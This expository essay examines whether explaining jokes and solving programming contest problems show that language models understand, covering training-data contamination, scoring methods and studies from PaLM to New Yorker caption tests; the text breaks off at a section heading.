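# Joke explanations and programming contests as tests of whether language models understand

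## What the two tasks test and what counts as understanding

A large language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since 2022, people have often cited two abilities as evidence that these models understand what they process. The models can explain why a joke is funny, and they can write programs that solve programming contest problems, including problems absent from their training data. On a podcast in June 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said of Google's PaLM model, "if it can say why a joke's funny, it really does understand". *Who's Laughing Now?* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025), a survey of research on humour and computers, quotes the remark. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual argument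 for contests, which is that the problems are mathematically strict, a machine grades the solutions, and a solver has to formalise the task, design a method and write it without bugs. The standing objection to both tests is that the training text may already have contained the answer.

In 1972 the psychologist Jerry Suls analysed a joke about a man named O'Riley, who stands trial for armed robbery. The jury finds him not guilty. "Wonderful," says O'Riley. "Does that mean I can keep the money?" To explain the joke, a person has to infer that O'Riley has the money and therefore committed the robbery, though this is never stated. That takes some knowledge of the world (robbers take money, juries sometimes acquit the guilty, an innocent man would have nothing to keep). It also takes some sense of O'Riley's state of mind. He thinks the verdict might let him keep the money, and doesn't realize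 that by asking he has confessed in court.

LiveCodeBench Pro reprints the contest problem as its example of number theory. A number consists of the digit d repeated n! times, where n! is the product 1 × 2 × … × n. Given n and d, a program must print which of the digits 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 divide the number. For n = 3 and d = 3, the number is 333333, and the answer is 1, 3, 7 and 9. But n can be as large as one billion, and at n = 20 the number already has more than two quintillion digits, so no computer can write it out.

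A person has to see that the program can check a handful of conditions on n and d without constructing the number itself. The digit 1 always divides the number, and 5 divides it only if d is 5. Divisibility by 3 and by 9 depends on the sum of the digits, which is d × n!. So 3 divides the number whenever n is at least 3 or d is a multiple of 3, and 9 divides it when n is at least 6, when d is 9, or when n is at least 3 and d is a multiple of 3. The condition for 7 follows from the fact that 111111 is a multiple of 7. Once n reaches 3, n! is a multiple of 6, so the number splits into blocks of six equal digits and 7 divides it whatever d is. For smaller n, 7 divides the number only if d is 7.

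Neither answer says much about the person who gives it if that person read it yesterday.

### What the training data may already contain

Training starts with text that a program has cut into short pieces called tokens. The network takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares this output with the token that actually came next, then slightly adjusts the network's numerical weights to make that token more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens before moving on to later stages. For Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data, these stages were practice on example answers, practice on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts earn a reward when they succeed. Reasoning models are language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning,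 to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Test problems can enter the training data at any of these stages.

A model cannot have memorised a problem first written after its training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data. It may have memorised an older problem, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most commercial models to check.

Contamination means that the training data contain test items, their answers or close variants of them. In Watermelon, a very easy problem from the contest site Codeforces, a program must decide whether a melon weighing w kilos can be cut into two parts that each weigh an even number of kilos. A solutions page on Codeforces gives the answer, that w must be even and greater than 2, along with code. Ecosyste.ms' *Watermelon*, a catalogue entry for a code repository, repeats the problem statement, including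 the limits of one second and 64 megabytes. Text scraped from the web very likely includes such pages, and a model that has stored them can produce the program by memorisation, meaning that it recalls the item or a near copy. Developers who try to keep exact copies out of the training data can still miss them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

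A near copy has the same solution as the original problem but different wording or details. The melon might become a cake, or the statement might appear in another language. Spiesberger and colleagues call such an item a semantic duplicate. They define the term broadly, to include any training example from which a solver could learn enough to solve the test item, such as a more general problem that the same algorithm solves. By that definition, 75.9% of the Codeforces problems in their test set had at least one duplicate in the Olmo 3 data they searched. The true figure is probably higher, since they searched only 1% of the pretraining text and checked only the closest matches. They did not test how much the duplicates raised Olmo's Codeforces score. Deleting exact copies does little to remove such material. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes more generally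 that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and old discussion threads can remain and still lead to the answer.

In the loosest form of contamination, the training data contains a great many items of the same type as the test item, but no copy of it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary solvers, one who has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain kind and one who has seen ten thousand. Both get full marks on the next problem, but the first may have to work through it step by step, while the second may rely on something like muscle memory.

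Spiesberger and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form, and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half left out of training. Reworded copies raised accuracy about as much as exact ones. The model's score on a related set of detective puzzles stayed flat, which suggests that it had learned the style of MuSR and little else. That control is weak, because Olmo was already scoring close to chance on the detective puzzles before the training.

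Whether this last kind of exposure should count against a solver is debatable. Human contestants prepare by working through hundreds of old problems, and nobody calls it cheating. Generalisation here means solving items that differ from the training items in ways that affect the solution. Practice on ten thousand problems can help a solver generalise, or it can raise the score without generalisation, and the score alone does not show which happened.

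### Incongruity and resolution

Marking an explanation of a joke requires some idea of what the explanation should contain. That idea usually comes from the incongruity theory of humour, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* describes as the dominant theory in philosophy and psychology. According to the theory, people are amused when something violates their mental patterns and expectations. A violation alone is not enough, because it can also frighten or disgust. In the 1970s Suls and another psychologist, Thomas Shultz, added that the hearer must resolve the incongruity by finding an interpretation of the joke that makes sense of it. Shultz considered an incongruity that nobody can resolve to be nonsense rather than humour.

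In the courtroom joke, the set-up leads the hearer to expect relief or thanks from O'Riley. His question about the money makes sense only if he is guilty and got away with it, so "not guilty" means just that the jury did not convict him. An explanation that mentions the acquittal and the money but leaves out O'Riley's guilt has missed the joke.

Ritchie (1999), in *Developing the Incongruity-Resolution Theory*, points out that two somewhat different theories go by this name. In one, the set-up has two readings from the start, the hearer notices only the obvious one, and the punchline forces a switch. Ritchie's example is "Why do birds fly south in winter?", answered by "It's too far to walk." The hearer takes the question to be about "south", but the answer treats it as a question about "fly". In Suls's version, the punchline makes no sense at first, and the hearer then looks for a rule that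 connects it to the set-up. The O'Riley joke fits either version. Suls also thought that the hearer of that joke predicts a particular next line, "Does that mean I can go now?", and laughs at the departure from it. Ritchie objects that there is no evidence for such an exact prediction, and that the hearer might equally expect "Thank you".

Ritchie wanted to work out what a computer would need to interpret a joke. It would have to extract the meaning of the set-up and choose the most likely reading, reason ahead to what might come next, recognise the punchline although nothing marks it, and then find an interpretation that covers the whole joke. The first step alone amounts to general text understanding, which partly explains why joke explanation came to look like such a demanding test.

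The theory does not cover all humour. Some theorists hold that resolution plays a part in only some humour and that amusement is not much like solving a puzzle. In one old riddle, for example, elephants paint their toenails red to hide in cherry trees, and it is hard to say what a full resolution would be.

### How a contest judges a program

A contest problem has a statement, bounds on the input, limits on running time and memory, and a few sample inputs with their correct outputs. The contestant submits a program, and an automated judge runs it on hidden tests (inputs the contestant has not seen) and returns a verdict. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) lists the standard verdicts: compile error, runtime error, time limit exceeded, wrong answer, and accepted. A program is accepted only if it gives the right output on every test. In the digit problem,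 a program that tried to build the number would run out of time or memory, and one that omitted the special case of n = 2 for the digit 7 would get "wrong answer".

How much an "accepted" verdict means depends a good deal on the hidden tests. Samples mostly illustrate the input format, and a faulty program can pass all of them. When *OJBench* (2025) added tests, the scores of all the models it examined went down. Codeforces does not publish its tests, so *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) submitted programs to the site by hand to learn the true verdicts. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) created its own tests. It started from 260 problems with 649 sample tests in total, had a language model propose harder inputs, computed the correct outputs with the official solutions, and ended up with 13,691 tests. By contrast, the study that lists the verdicts ran each program on at most three public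 tests, so "accepted" means much less there than in a contest.

Language models give different answers on different attempts, so researchers report how many attempts a score allows. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves on a single attempt, and pass@k the share for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Running k attempts once and looking for a success gives a noisy figure. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) set out a better estimate: generate a larger number n of programs for a problem, count the number c that pass, and compute the chance that a random draw of k of them contains at least one that passes:

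$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The reported score is the average over all problems. If 50 of 200 programs for one problem pass, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.95. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same numbers but gives 0.94 for ten attempts, the result of the shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.25)^10. According to the 2021 paper, this shortcut gives slightly low estimates on average. A model that usually fails a problem can still score close to 1 on pass@10, because it doesn't have to pick out the successful attempt itself.

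Counting solved problems treats an easy one and a very hard one alike. Contest ratings correct for that. The founder of Codeforces, who posts there as MikeMirzayanov, put the site's problems on the same scale as its contestants, so that a contestant has an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating in a typical round. The general formula is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\text{problem rating} - \text{solver rating})/400}}$$

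The digit problem has a rating of 1100. For a contestant rated 1500, the exponent is (1100 − 1500)/400 = −1, so P = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. A contestant rated 1100 has a chance of about 0.09 of solving a problem rated 1500. Problem ratings are also somewhat noisy. In a reply to the announcement, one user wrote that a team-contest problem deserved a rating of about 1500 but had received 2500 because teams had not bothered to read its long statement.

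Researchers can also use the formula to estimate a model's rating, by recording which problems it solves and finding the rating that best fits the results. Both *OpenDeepThink* (2026) and *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) rate models this way. Alternatively, researchers can place the model in the standings of a past contest, where speed and failed submissions also count, and calculate the rating its rank implies.

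Such ratings are less exact than they look, and they mean little unless we know the conditions under which they were measured. The first report on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, gave it 2,029, and a later report gave the same version 1,530. For a problem rated 2,029, the higher figure implies a 50% chance of success and the lower one about 5%. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng and colleagues shifted ratings up to 394 points by submitting a model's failed and successful programs in a different order, and shifted one model's rating up to 1,122 points by switching between contests for stronger and weaker contestants. These maximums come from only eight contests. Running a model again could matter even more. On one contest, two runs of DeepSeek v3.1, a later model from the same company, came out 1,348 points apart because it solved one problem in one run and none in the other.

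### Checking an explanation and checking a program

No such judge exists for explanations. A person or a second language model has to read them, and experts do not always agree on the right answer. Ritchie reviews published analyses of a children's riddle, "Why did the cookie cry? Because its mother had been a wafer so long." Shultz holds that the hearer first takes "wafer" as a biscuit and then hears "away for". Two critics report that most people hear "away for" first. Another pair of psychologists finds three incongruities in the riddle, including that a cookie has a mother. A marker could fairly accept several explanations, and would need a rule for how much each must include.

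Loakman and colleagues argue that asking a model to explain a joke is nonetheless a better test than asking it whether a text is a joke. A model can answer a yes-or-no question correctly by statistical accident, but it is very unlikely to produce a coherent explanation that way. That seems right about luck, but a model could also produce a coherent explanation by recalling one it has stored.

Recall is also harder to rule out for jokes, since they rarely have a known date of origin and people change the names and settings when they retell them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jokes about the stupidity of a neighbouring people are told all over the world, with a different target in each place. O'Riley could as easily be a banker or a politician. A test-maker who writes down a joke heard last week cannot be sure that it wasn't already on the web twenty years ago.

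Contest problems are published at a known time, so researchers can compare the date with a model's training cutoff. The LiveCodeBench Pro team collects problems while contests are still running, before solutions or discussions are online. A stricter, prospective test uses only problems that did not exist when the developers finalized the system. A new problem may still rest on an old idea, so a date after the cutoff rules out training on that exact problem but not looser kinds of contamination.

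Joke explanations also have an advantage over programs as a test of understanding. An explanation gives reasons, so a reader can find a missing step, whereas a program can be accepted without any account of why it works.

### Three senses of "understanding"

Hinton's phrase "really does understand" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement over these tests comes from people who mean different ones.

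In one sense, a solver understands a joke or a problem if it still answers correctly when the names, numbers and wording change, and if it changes its answer when the correct answer changes. For example, if O'Riley asked whether he could keep his hat, the solver should no longer say that he had confessed.

Another sense of understanding requires the right kind of internal process. Nwadike and colleagues take this view of reasoning, which they define as a search through intermediate steps whose number and order depend on the problem. They argue that correct final answers are poor evidence of reasoning. A solver that outputs a stored program for the digit problem passes every hidden test without understanding the problem in this sense.

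The last sense requires that words such as "money" and "jury" relate somehow to actual money and juries, not only to other words. Philosophers dispute whether text alone can supply this connection. The requirement matters more for the courtroom joke than for the digit problem, whose statement gives a solver nearly everything they need to know about d and n.

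## Explaining jokes, from PaLM in 2022 to a test of 600 jokes in 2025

Joke explanation became a well-known test of language models in April 2022, when Google announced PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights. Google advertised that PaLM could explain "novel jokes not found on the web". In *PaLM: Scaling Language Modeling with Pathways* (2022), Chowdhery and colleagues printed a handful of jokes, each with PaLM's explanation. Hinton's remark about understanding refers to this demonstration.

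### PaLM's explanations

PaLM's prompt (the text that a model receives and continues) began with two jokes and their explanations, followed by the joke that PaLM had to explain. One example was "The problem with kleptomaniacs is that they always take things literally." The other recommended borrowing money from a pessimist, who won't expect it back. The examples were there to get PaLM to answer in the same form, with a sentence or two on the usual meaning or expectation and then how the joke departs from it.

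PaLM gave one explanation per joke, choosing the most probable next token at each step, so the authors could not generate twenty answers and print the best. They also wrote the test jokes themselves, so PaLM was very unlikely to have stored explanations of them. The Next Web's *AI sucks at telling jokes — but it’s great at analyzing them* (2022) quotes their caveat that the jokes "share abstract premises with existing jokes", such as wordplay and reversed expectations. A bigger weakness is that the authors chose which jokes to print, did not report how many others they had tried, and gave no score, so readers cannot tell whether PaLM explained most of the jokes well or only a few.

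In one of the jokes, the narrator was supposed to start writing a paper at 5:00 PM but began playing with a "cool new language model for 10 minutes". Then it is suddenly 9:30. PaLM wrote that the joke was about "how time flies when you're having fun", and that the person thought ten minutes had passed when "it was actually 4.5 hours". This explanation gets the main idea right and correctly calculates the elapsed time, which the joke doesn't state.

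But the explanation is only partly right. PaLM treated the ten minutes as an honest mistake, while the narrator is telling the story afterwards and knows what time it is. "Ten minutes" is what people promise themselves before they put off work, and the narrator repeats it deadpan. PaLM mentioned the paper but not that it went unwritten. It also missed that the narrator is presumably one of PaLM's authors and the cool new model is PaLM, though it could not have learned this from the prompt.

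An outside user then gave GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, the same two examples and six of the jokes, and kept the first answer to each. GPT-3 wrote that the ten-minutes joke was about procrastination, which PaLM had left out. It did much worse on most of the others. In one, a man gets excited when he smells food and alert when the doorbell rings, and his girlfriend is ecstatic to see someone she saw five hours ago. PaLM identified these as traits of dogs. GPT-3 described a match between an excited person and a calm one, then added something about a pessimist and an optimist, apparently left over from the example about borrowing money. For the pun "no good seed goes unpunished", PaLM gave the proverb behind it and explained that a seed is a number used to start a random number generator. GPT-3 wrote a paragraph about how neural networks learn and never mentioned the proverb.

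Another joke compares *War and Peace* with "the CL" for an intern's whole project. CL stands for "change list", Google's term for a batch of code changes that a colleague has to review. PaLM correctly wrote about reviewing code. GPT-3 guessed that CL meant "cover letter", or "command line" when a different user tried it. GPT-3 may have recognized that the joke compares two daunting pieces of reading without knowing the jargon, which is a different failure from missing the dogs.

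The comparison favours PaLM, but it is uneven because the GPT-3 user reported every result, while how Google chose its examples is unknown. One early reader wrote in the newsletter *PaLM, DALL-E 2, Chinchilla, Chain-of-thought prompting, Values and Culture in NLP* that they had not expected current models to explain jokes at all, and that these examples were the most impressive part of the paper. The reader also called the evidence anecdotal and asked for more robust benchmarks.

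### ChatGPT's 25 jokes

In early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jentzsch and Kersting asked it for a joke a thousand times, using ten different wordings and a new conversation each time. *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (Jentzsch and Kersting, 2023) reports that about 90% of the 1,008 jokes it produced were versions of the same 25, and the four most frequent made up half. A joke about a scarecrow that won an award for being "outstanding in his field" appeared 140 times. All 25 were old jokes that a web search finds word for word.

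Jentzsch and Kersting then asked ChatGPT to explain each of the 25, and judged 23 of the explanations valid. That figure is hard to interpret, because these were the jokes ChatGPT was most likely to have memorised, perhaps with explanations. They also marked leniently, accepting ChatGPT's explanation of a joke in which a tomato turns red because it "saw the salad dressing". The tomato is blushing because it has seen the salad getting dressed. ChatGPT noticed that "dressing" has two meanings but took the second to be something like "looking nice", and never explained why a nice-looking salad would embarrass a tomato.

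One of the two failures is more informative about memorisation. ChatGPT correctly explained the old joke about the chicken that crossed the road as an anti-joke, in which the surprise is that the answer is dull. In a variant, the chicken crosses the playground "to get to the other slide", a pun on "side" in the original. ChatGPT instead explained it as a pun on playground slides and slides in baseball. It had told this variant 33 times in the first experiment, yet it did not connect it to the original.

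They also tested a sentence that was hardly a joke, a riddle ChatGPT had once produced about a cookie that goes to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized". When they asked ChatGPT why this was funny, it replied that the word was a pun on "categorized" and that the cookie was trying to fit into a certain mould. The question may be partly at fault, because it assumed the sentence was a funny joke.

ChatGPT did better when asked a neutral question, "What kind of sentence is that". Jentzsch and Kersting rewrote the 25 jokes in several ways. When they took out the wordplay along with either the silly topic or the question-and-answer form, ChatGPT never called the result a joke. When they took out only the wordplay, it still called nearly half of the sentences jokes. When they kept the pun but turned the riddle into a plain statement with "because", it failed to recognise about half of the jokes. Surface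 form clearly led ChatGPT both to see jokes where there were none and to miss real ones, a weakness that later researchers measured with altered puns.

As of April 2026, some models still explained things that weren't jokes. *I See What You Did There* (2026) tested models that take both images and text on picture puns mixed with non-puns. When the instructions leaned towards "pun", some models rejected about 90% of the non-puns in the explanation task, while one openly available model rejected only about 13% of those built on a word with two meanings. That model's figure rose by 49 percentage points when the instructions leaned the other way. The wording of the question could therefore have caused much of the invented explanation in 2023.

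### How the 600-joke test worked

The PaLM paper gave no score, and Jentzsch and Kersting marked explanations of only 25 familiar jokes. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025) used a detailed marking scheme and 600 jokes, 150 of each of four types, which was enough to compare the types.

Half of the jokes in the collection are puns from a 2017 research competition. In a homographic pun, one spelling has two meanings, as with the maths book that is sad because it has too many problems. In a heterographic pun, a word sounds like a different word. For example, someone who has swallowed food colouring might feel they have "dyed a little inside".

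The other 300 are among the most popular jokes from a forum on Reddit, a discussion site. Half of these need only general knowledge. In one, the speaker's girlfriend is like the square root of −100, "a solid 10, but also imaginary". (The square root of −100 is 10i, where i is the imaginary unit.) The other half are topical, so the reader has to know about particular people, works or events. In one, the speaker advises anyone going to Stan Lee's funeral to stay after the ceremony.

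One author wrote a reference explanation for every joke, and three students checked the explanations. The team then asked eight models to explain each joke in about 100 words, which gave 4,800 explanations. The models were a large and a small version of each of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, plus two Llama models that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1.

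Each explanation received two scores from 0 to 5, one for accuracy (whether its claims are correct) and one for completeness (whether it covers everything that matters to the joke). An explanation that only names the right pun word could get 5 for accuracy but about 2 for completeness, while one that covers everything but adds a false claim could get 5 for completeness and about 3 for accuracy. Loakman and colleagues called an explanation "good" if it scored at least 4 on both. PaLM's explanation of the ten-minutes joke would probably get 4 or 5 for accuracy and 3 or 4 for completeness, so it would count as good only if its completeness score were 4.

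A single author marked all 4,800 explanations in about 40 hours, or 30 seconds each. To check this marking, two students marked 320 of the explanations again. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when markers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, was 0.574 for accuracy and 0.553 for completeness. More than 80% of the scores were within one point of each other. But one point can separate a good explanation from a poor one, and the author and the students disagreed about whether an explanation was good or poor in roughly one case in five. This disagreement affects averages over thousands of explanations less than it affects the verdict on any single one.

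The team also had another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, mark everything against the reference explanations. Its alpha with the author was 0.565 for accuracy and 0.519 for completeness, close to the students' figures, but its scores correlated less strongly with the author's (0.641 and 0.602) than the students' did (0.765 and 0.795). It's a usable substitute for a second human marker, though any omissions in the reference explanations carry over into its marking.

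Cheaper automatic measures hardly worked. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of the words in two texts, gave GPT-4o between 0.87 and 0.89 and the model that the human marker ranked last between 0.86 and 0.88, depending on the type of joke.

Researchers who work on cartoon captions have scored explanations in other ways. *Humor Bench* (2025) reports the share of a joke's required elements that an explanation identifies. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to give each explanation a single score from 1 to 5, based on how well it would explain the joke to a friend who doesn't get it. A list of required elements leaves the marker less room for judgment, but someone still has to choose the elements.

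### Which jokes the models could explain

GPT-4o scored highest on every type of joke. The models generally scored lower on completeness than on accuracy, so they left things out more often than they made things up. GPT-4o wrote the longest explanations, which might help with completeness, although Gemini's were short and did not seem less complete as a result.

Loakman and colleagues used a logistic regression to estimate how model size and joke type changed the odds of a good explanation. The coefficient for a large model was 1.707, which is the logarithm of a multiplier, so the odds were about $e^{1.707} \approx 5.5$ times as high for large models as for small ones. Joke types were apparently compared with heterographic puns, the only type without its own coefficient. Homographic puns had about 1.8 times the odds of a good explanation, non-topical Reddit jokes 0.60 times and topical ones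 0.56 times. If a model had a 50% chance of explaining a heterographic pun well, its chances with the other three types would be about 64%, 38% and 36%.

These figures support the claim that Reddit jokes are harder for models than puns. Loakman and colleagues also conclude that topical jokes are harder than every other type, but the regression is much less convincing evidence for that. The gap between 38% and 36% is so small that, with 1,200 explanations of each type, it could easily be due to chance. The better evidence about topical jokes is that the small models fell furthest behind the large ones on them, as one would expect if small models store fewer facts about particular events.

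Heterographic puns were harder than homographic ones, probably because language models learn from spelling. Models often claimed that the pun word sounded like another word when the two sounded little alike. *PunGraph* (2026) found the same problem when it had the small model Qwen2.5-7B supply the word behind a pun. It measured similarity in sound by counting the changes needed to turn one word's phonetic transcription into the other's, and most of the errors were words that did not sound similar enough.

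In their survey, Loakman and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Gemini 1.5's explanations improved by about 2.5% to 4% when it received a recording of each joke read aloud by a computer. The small gain suggests that sound is only part of the difficulty, at least for that model.

The two models with DeepSeek's extra reasoning training did no better than the rest, and the 8-billion-weight version came last of the eight. Loakman and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code does not carry over to jokes, and that a small model which starts with a decent answer can abandon it over a long chain of steps. They did not test this explanation. Both models were also Llama models trained to imitate R1, so the result is weak evidence about R1 itself, and even weaker evidence about the reasoning models of late 2026.

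### Knowing the event and getting the joke

A poor explanation of a topical joke can mean that the model lacks a fact, or that it has the facts but fails to connect them. In the Stan Lee joke, the reader first notices that the advice is odd, since people normally leave when a funeral is over. To make sense of it, the reader needs to know that Lee helped create many of the Marvel superheroes, and that fans stay in their seats after Marvel films because the films are known for extra scenes after the credits. The reader then has to treat the funeral as if it were one of those films, so that it may have one more scene, perhaps with Lee in it.

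A model with no information about the extra scenes might write that the speaker wants the mourners to show respect, an error caused by a gap in knowledge. Another model might mention Marvel, the films and the credits, and still explain the joke as a tribute to Lee's loyal fans. That explanation would include all the facts but not connect the filmgoers' habit of waiting through the credits to the funeral, which is how the joke works.

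One way to tell these apart is to add the missing fact to the prompt and see whether the explanation becomes correct. But adding a sentence about scenes after the credits also reveals which fact matters, and identifying that fact is a large part of getting the joke. A fairer test would supply a long article about Marvel that mentions the scenes in the middle. Loakman and colleagues collected links to background material for the topical jokes but did not use them in their analysis.

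They do examine one randomly chosen topical joke in more detail. It refers to the Tide Pod Challenge of 2018, in which teenagers dared each other to eat poisonous laundry detergent capsules. The joke is that Tide's maker sold so many capsules to teenagers as snacks that it could afford an expensive Super Bowl advertisement. All the large versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama identified the challenge, but none of the small versions did.

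The small models did not all fail in the same way. GPT-4o Mini wrote that "teenagers are known for being messy eaters" and so push up sales of detergent. The fact is wrong, but like the right one, it connects teenagers to higher sales and higher sales to the advertisement. GPT-4o Mini got most of the mechanism right and guessed the missing fact. The small Llama and Gemini models named no event and attributed the humour to absurdity, which could be said of almost any joke.

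Even here, the small models may have had some record of the Tide Pod Challenge and failed to bring it up because the joke never mentions it by name. All the models had training data that ran to at least 2023, five years after the challenge. Asking each model directly what the challenge was would have helped to settle this.

A smaller study also suggests that models fail to explain some jokes because they lack information. For *Re-defining Humor Data Objects for AI Humor Research* (2026), researchers had a model explain jokes from transcripts, then checked 31 of the explanations by hand and accepted 17. They attributed seven of the 14 rejections to missing context, five to things that text alone could not convey, and two to names that the explanation did not properly account for. They classified none of the 14 as cases where the model had everything it needed and still missed the joke. The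 sample is small, and the researchers relied on their own opinion of each joke. They also found that the model often invented a full explanation when the transcript didn't contain enough to support one, much as ChatGPT had done with the cookie.

### Old jokes and newer models

All 600 jokes were public before the models' training cutoffs. The Reddit jokes date from 2008 to 2019, and the puns come from the 2017 competition. Loakman and colleagues accept that the models had probably seen most of them. But they argue that explanations are much rarer online than jokes, since readers who vote for a joke have usually understood it and don't need to ask. They checked some jokes by hand and seldom found an explanation.

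That defence is reasonable for the Reddit jokes but weaker for the puns. In 2022 another group published written explanations for part of the same pun collection, as Loakman and colleagues mention in their review of earlier datasets. If some of the 300 puns belong to that part, the models may have trained on those explanations. Memorisation could then account for some of the puns' better scores, and the true gap between puns and Reddit jokes could be smaller than the measured one.

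A cleaner test would use jokes as new as PaLM's and mark the explanations as carefully as the 600-joke study did. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test of text jokes for this year's models, or even repeated the 600-joke test on them. Researchers still cite the older results. *Harm or Humor* (March 2026) relies partly on Jentzsch and Kersting and on Loakman and colleagues for the statement that language models "often struggle to truly comprehend jokes". Those two studies tested ChatGPT in early 2023 and a group of models mostly from 2024.

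The rest of the evidence from 2026 is informal. The blog post *Progress in the artificial "comprehension" of humor* (2026) describes a few subtle jokes that the largest models available to its author had failed on until February. For ChessBase's *Does AI understand chess humour?* (2026), a writer showed chess cartoons to several chatbots and called the experiments "not conclusive". GPT-4o, the best model in the 600-joke test, dates from May 2024. Language models have since improved so much at other tasks that a current one would probably score well above GPT-4o, but the size of the gain is a guess.

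## The New Yorker cartoon caption contest

Joke explanations need human graders, who disagree with one another. The caption contest in *The New Yorker* gives researchers something closer to an answer key, because its records show which cartoon each caption was written for and roughly how much people liked it. Each week the magazine publishes a cartoon without a caption, and readers typically submit five or six thousand suggestions. The editors choose three finalists, and readers vote for a winner.

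*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) turned the 704 usable cartoons from 14 years of contests into three tasks for language models.

### Matching, ranking and explaining

One cartoon shows absurdly large mugs, and the winning caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" Mugs that size would need a whole cow's worth of milk. In the matching task, a model picks this caption out of five. The other four were finalists in other contests, such as "They only allow one carry-on." In the ranking task, the model chooses between a finalist and a weaker caption for the same cartoon, here "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous." In the explanation task, the model writes why the caption is funny. Crowdworkers then compare its text with a human explanation, without knowing which is which.

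In May 2023 GPT-4 matched 84.5% of the captions to their cartoons, where guessing would give 20%. It worked from written descriptions of the cartoons, with five solved examples in the prompt. Three people who saw the cartoons got 94%. The best model that worked from the images, a version of CLIP that the researchers had trained further on the contest, got 62.3%. CLIP is a small model that scores how well an image and a text go together.

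In the ranking task, Hessel and colleagues separated the crowd's favourites from the editors' choices. GPT-4 agreed with the crowd on 73.3% of pairs, and three people agreed on 83.7%. With the editors, GPT-4 agreed on 68.2% and the people on 64.6%, so those pairs seem to test knowledge of the editors' taste at least as much as a sense of humour. All the human figures come from the same three people, two of whom co-wrote the study.

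Crowdworkers preferred the human explanation to GPT-4's in 67.7% of 130 pairs. All three judges of a pair chose the human text in 39 cases and GPT-4's in eight. The design somewhat favoured the human side. One author wrote most of the explanations and skipped 53 captions that they did not understand, so the comparison left out jokes that had defeated the human writer. GPT-4 also had to rely on a description of each cartoon, and when all three judges preferred the human text, it had usually misread the scene. In one cartoon, two cavepeople in a hole look at a man in a cave, and the caption is "Personally, I'm not a big fan of modern architecture." GPT-4 took the hole to be the modern architecture.

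### How far topic words go

Another cartoon shows four birds around a boardroom table. The right caption is "We have to stop eating the seed money", and the other choices mention a kilt, the founding fathers, wearing protection and an offshore account. Hessel and colleagues drew the wrong captions at random from other contests, so they are usually about something else. A solver can choose correctly by knowing that birds eat seed and boardrooms deal with money. It doesn't need to know that seed money is the capital that starts a company, or to see that these directors are eating theirs.

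GPT-4 used both approaches on one question, in which Godzilla is waiting in line at a book signing and the right caption is "'MEET ??'. I heard 'EAT'." It rejected the other four captions largely because they had no connection to the scene, but its reasoning also identified the joke, that Godzilla misheard "meet" as "eat".

CLIP gives a rough idea of how much association alone can achieve. Without any training on the contest, it matched 56.6% of the captions, nearly three times the rate of guessing, though it cannot write an explanation. GPT-4 scored 84.5%, so crude association probably doesn't account for all of its success, but a correct match is still much weaker evidence of understanding than a correct explanation.

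The ranking task has a different shortcut. Hessel and colleagues trained a model on the captions alone, and it picked the editors' finalist in 64.5% of pairs, almost exactly the score of the three people who saw the cartoons. Something in the wording evidently distinguishes finalists, even though the researchers had chosen rival captions of similar length and punctuation. On the crowd's favourites, the same model scored 59.4%, well below the human 83.7%, so the crowd's version of the task is the better test.

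### What a written description gives away

GPT-4 could not view the cartoons in this experiment, so crowdworkers described them. They wrote down the setting, what the cartoon literally shows and what is unusual about it, and added links to relevant Wikipedia articles. For the book signing, they wrote that the giant lizard does not belong in a bookstore, and they linked to Godzilla. For a cartoon of a monkey at a typewriter, their links included the infinite monkey theorem, the idea that a monkey typing for long enough would produce Shakespeare.

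On the incongruity theory, a person who looks at a cartoon has to notice what is wrong with the scene and then see how the caption makes sense of it. A written description already includes what is wrong. It also leaves out most of the drawing, so the details it includes probably matter. GPT-4's score of 84.5%, which it got using descriptions, is therefore not really comparable with the 94% scored by people who had only the picture.

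When Hessel and colleagues replaced human descriptions of the cartoons with a vision model's output, the accuracy of the language model T5-11B fell from 70.8% to 51.8%. Two years later, in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked 379 descriptions by GPT-4o, a better vision model, and still found faults in 23.5% of them. One described a snake halfway through swallowing a calf-like animal as a turtle facing a snake.

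### Old cartoons in the training data

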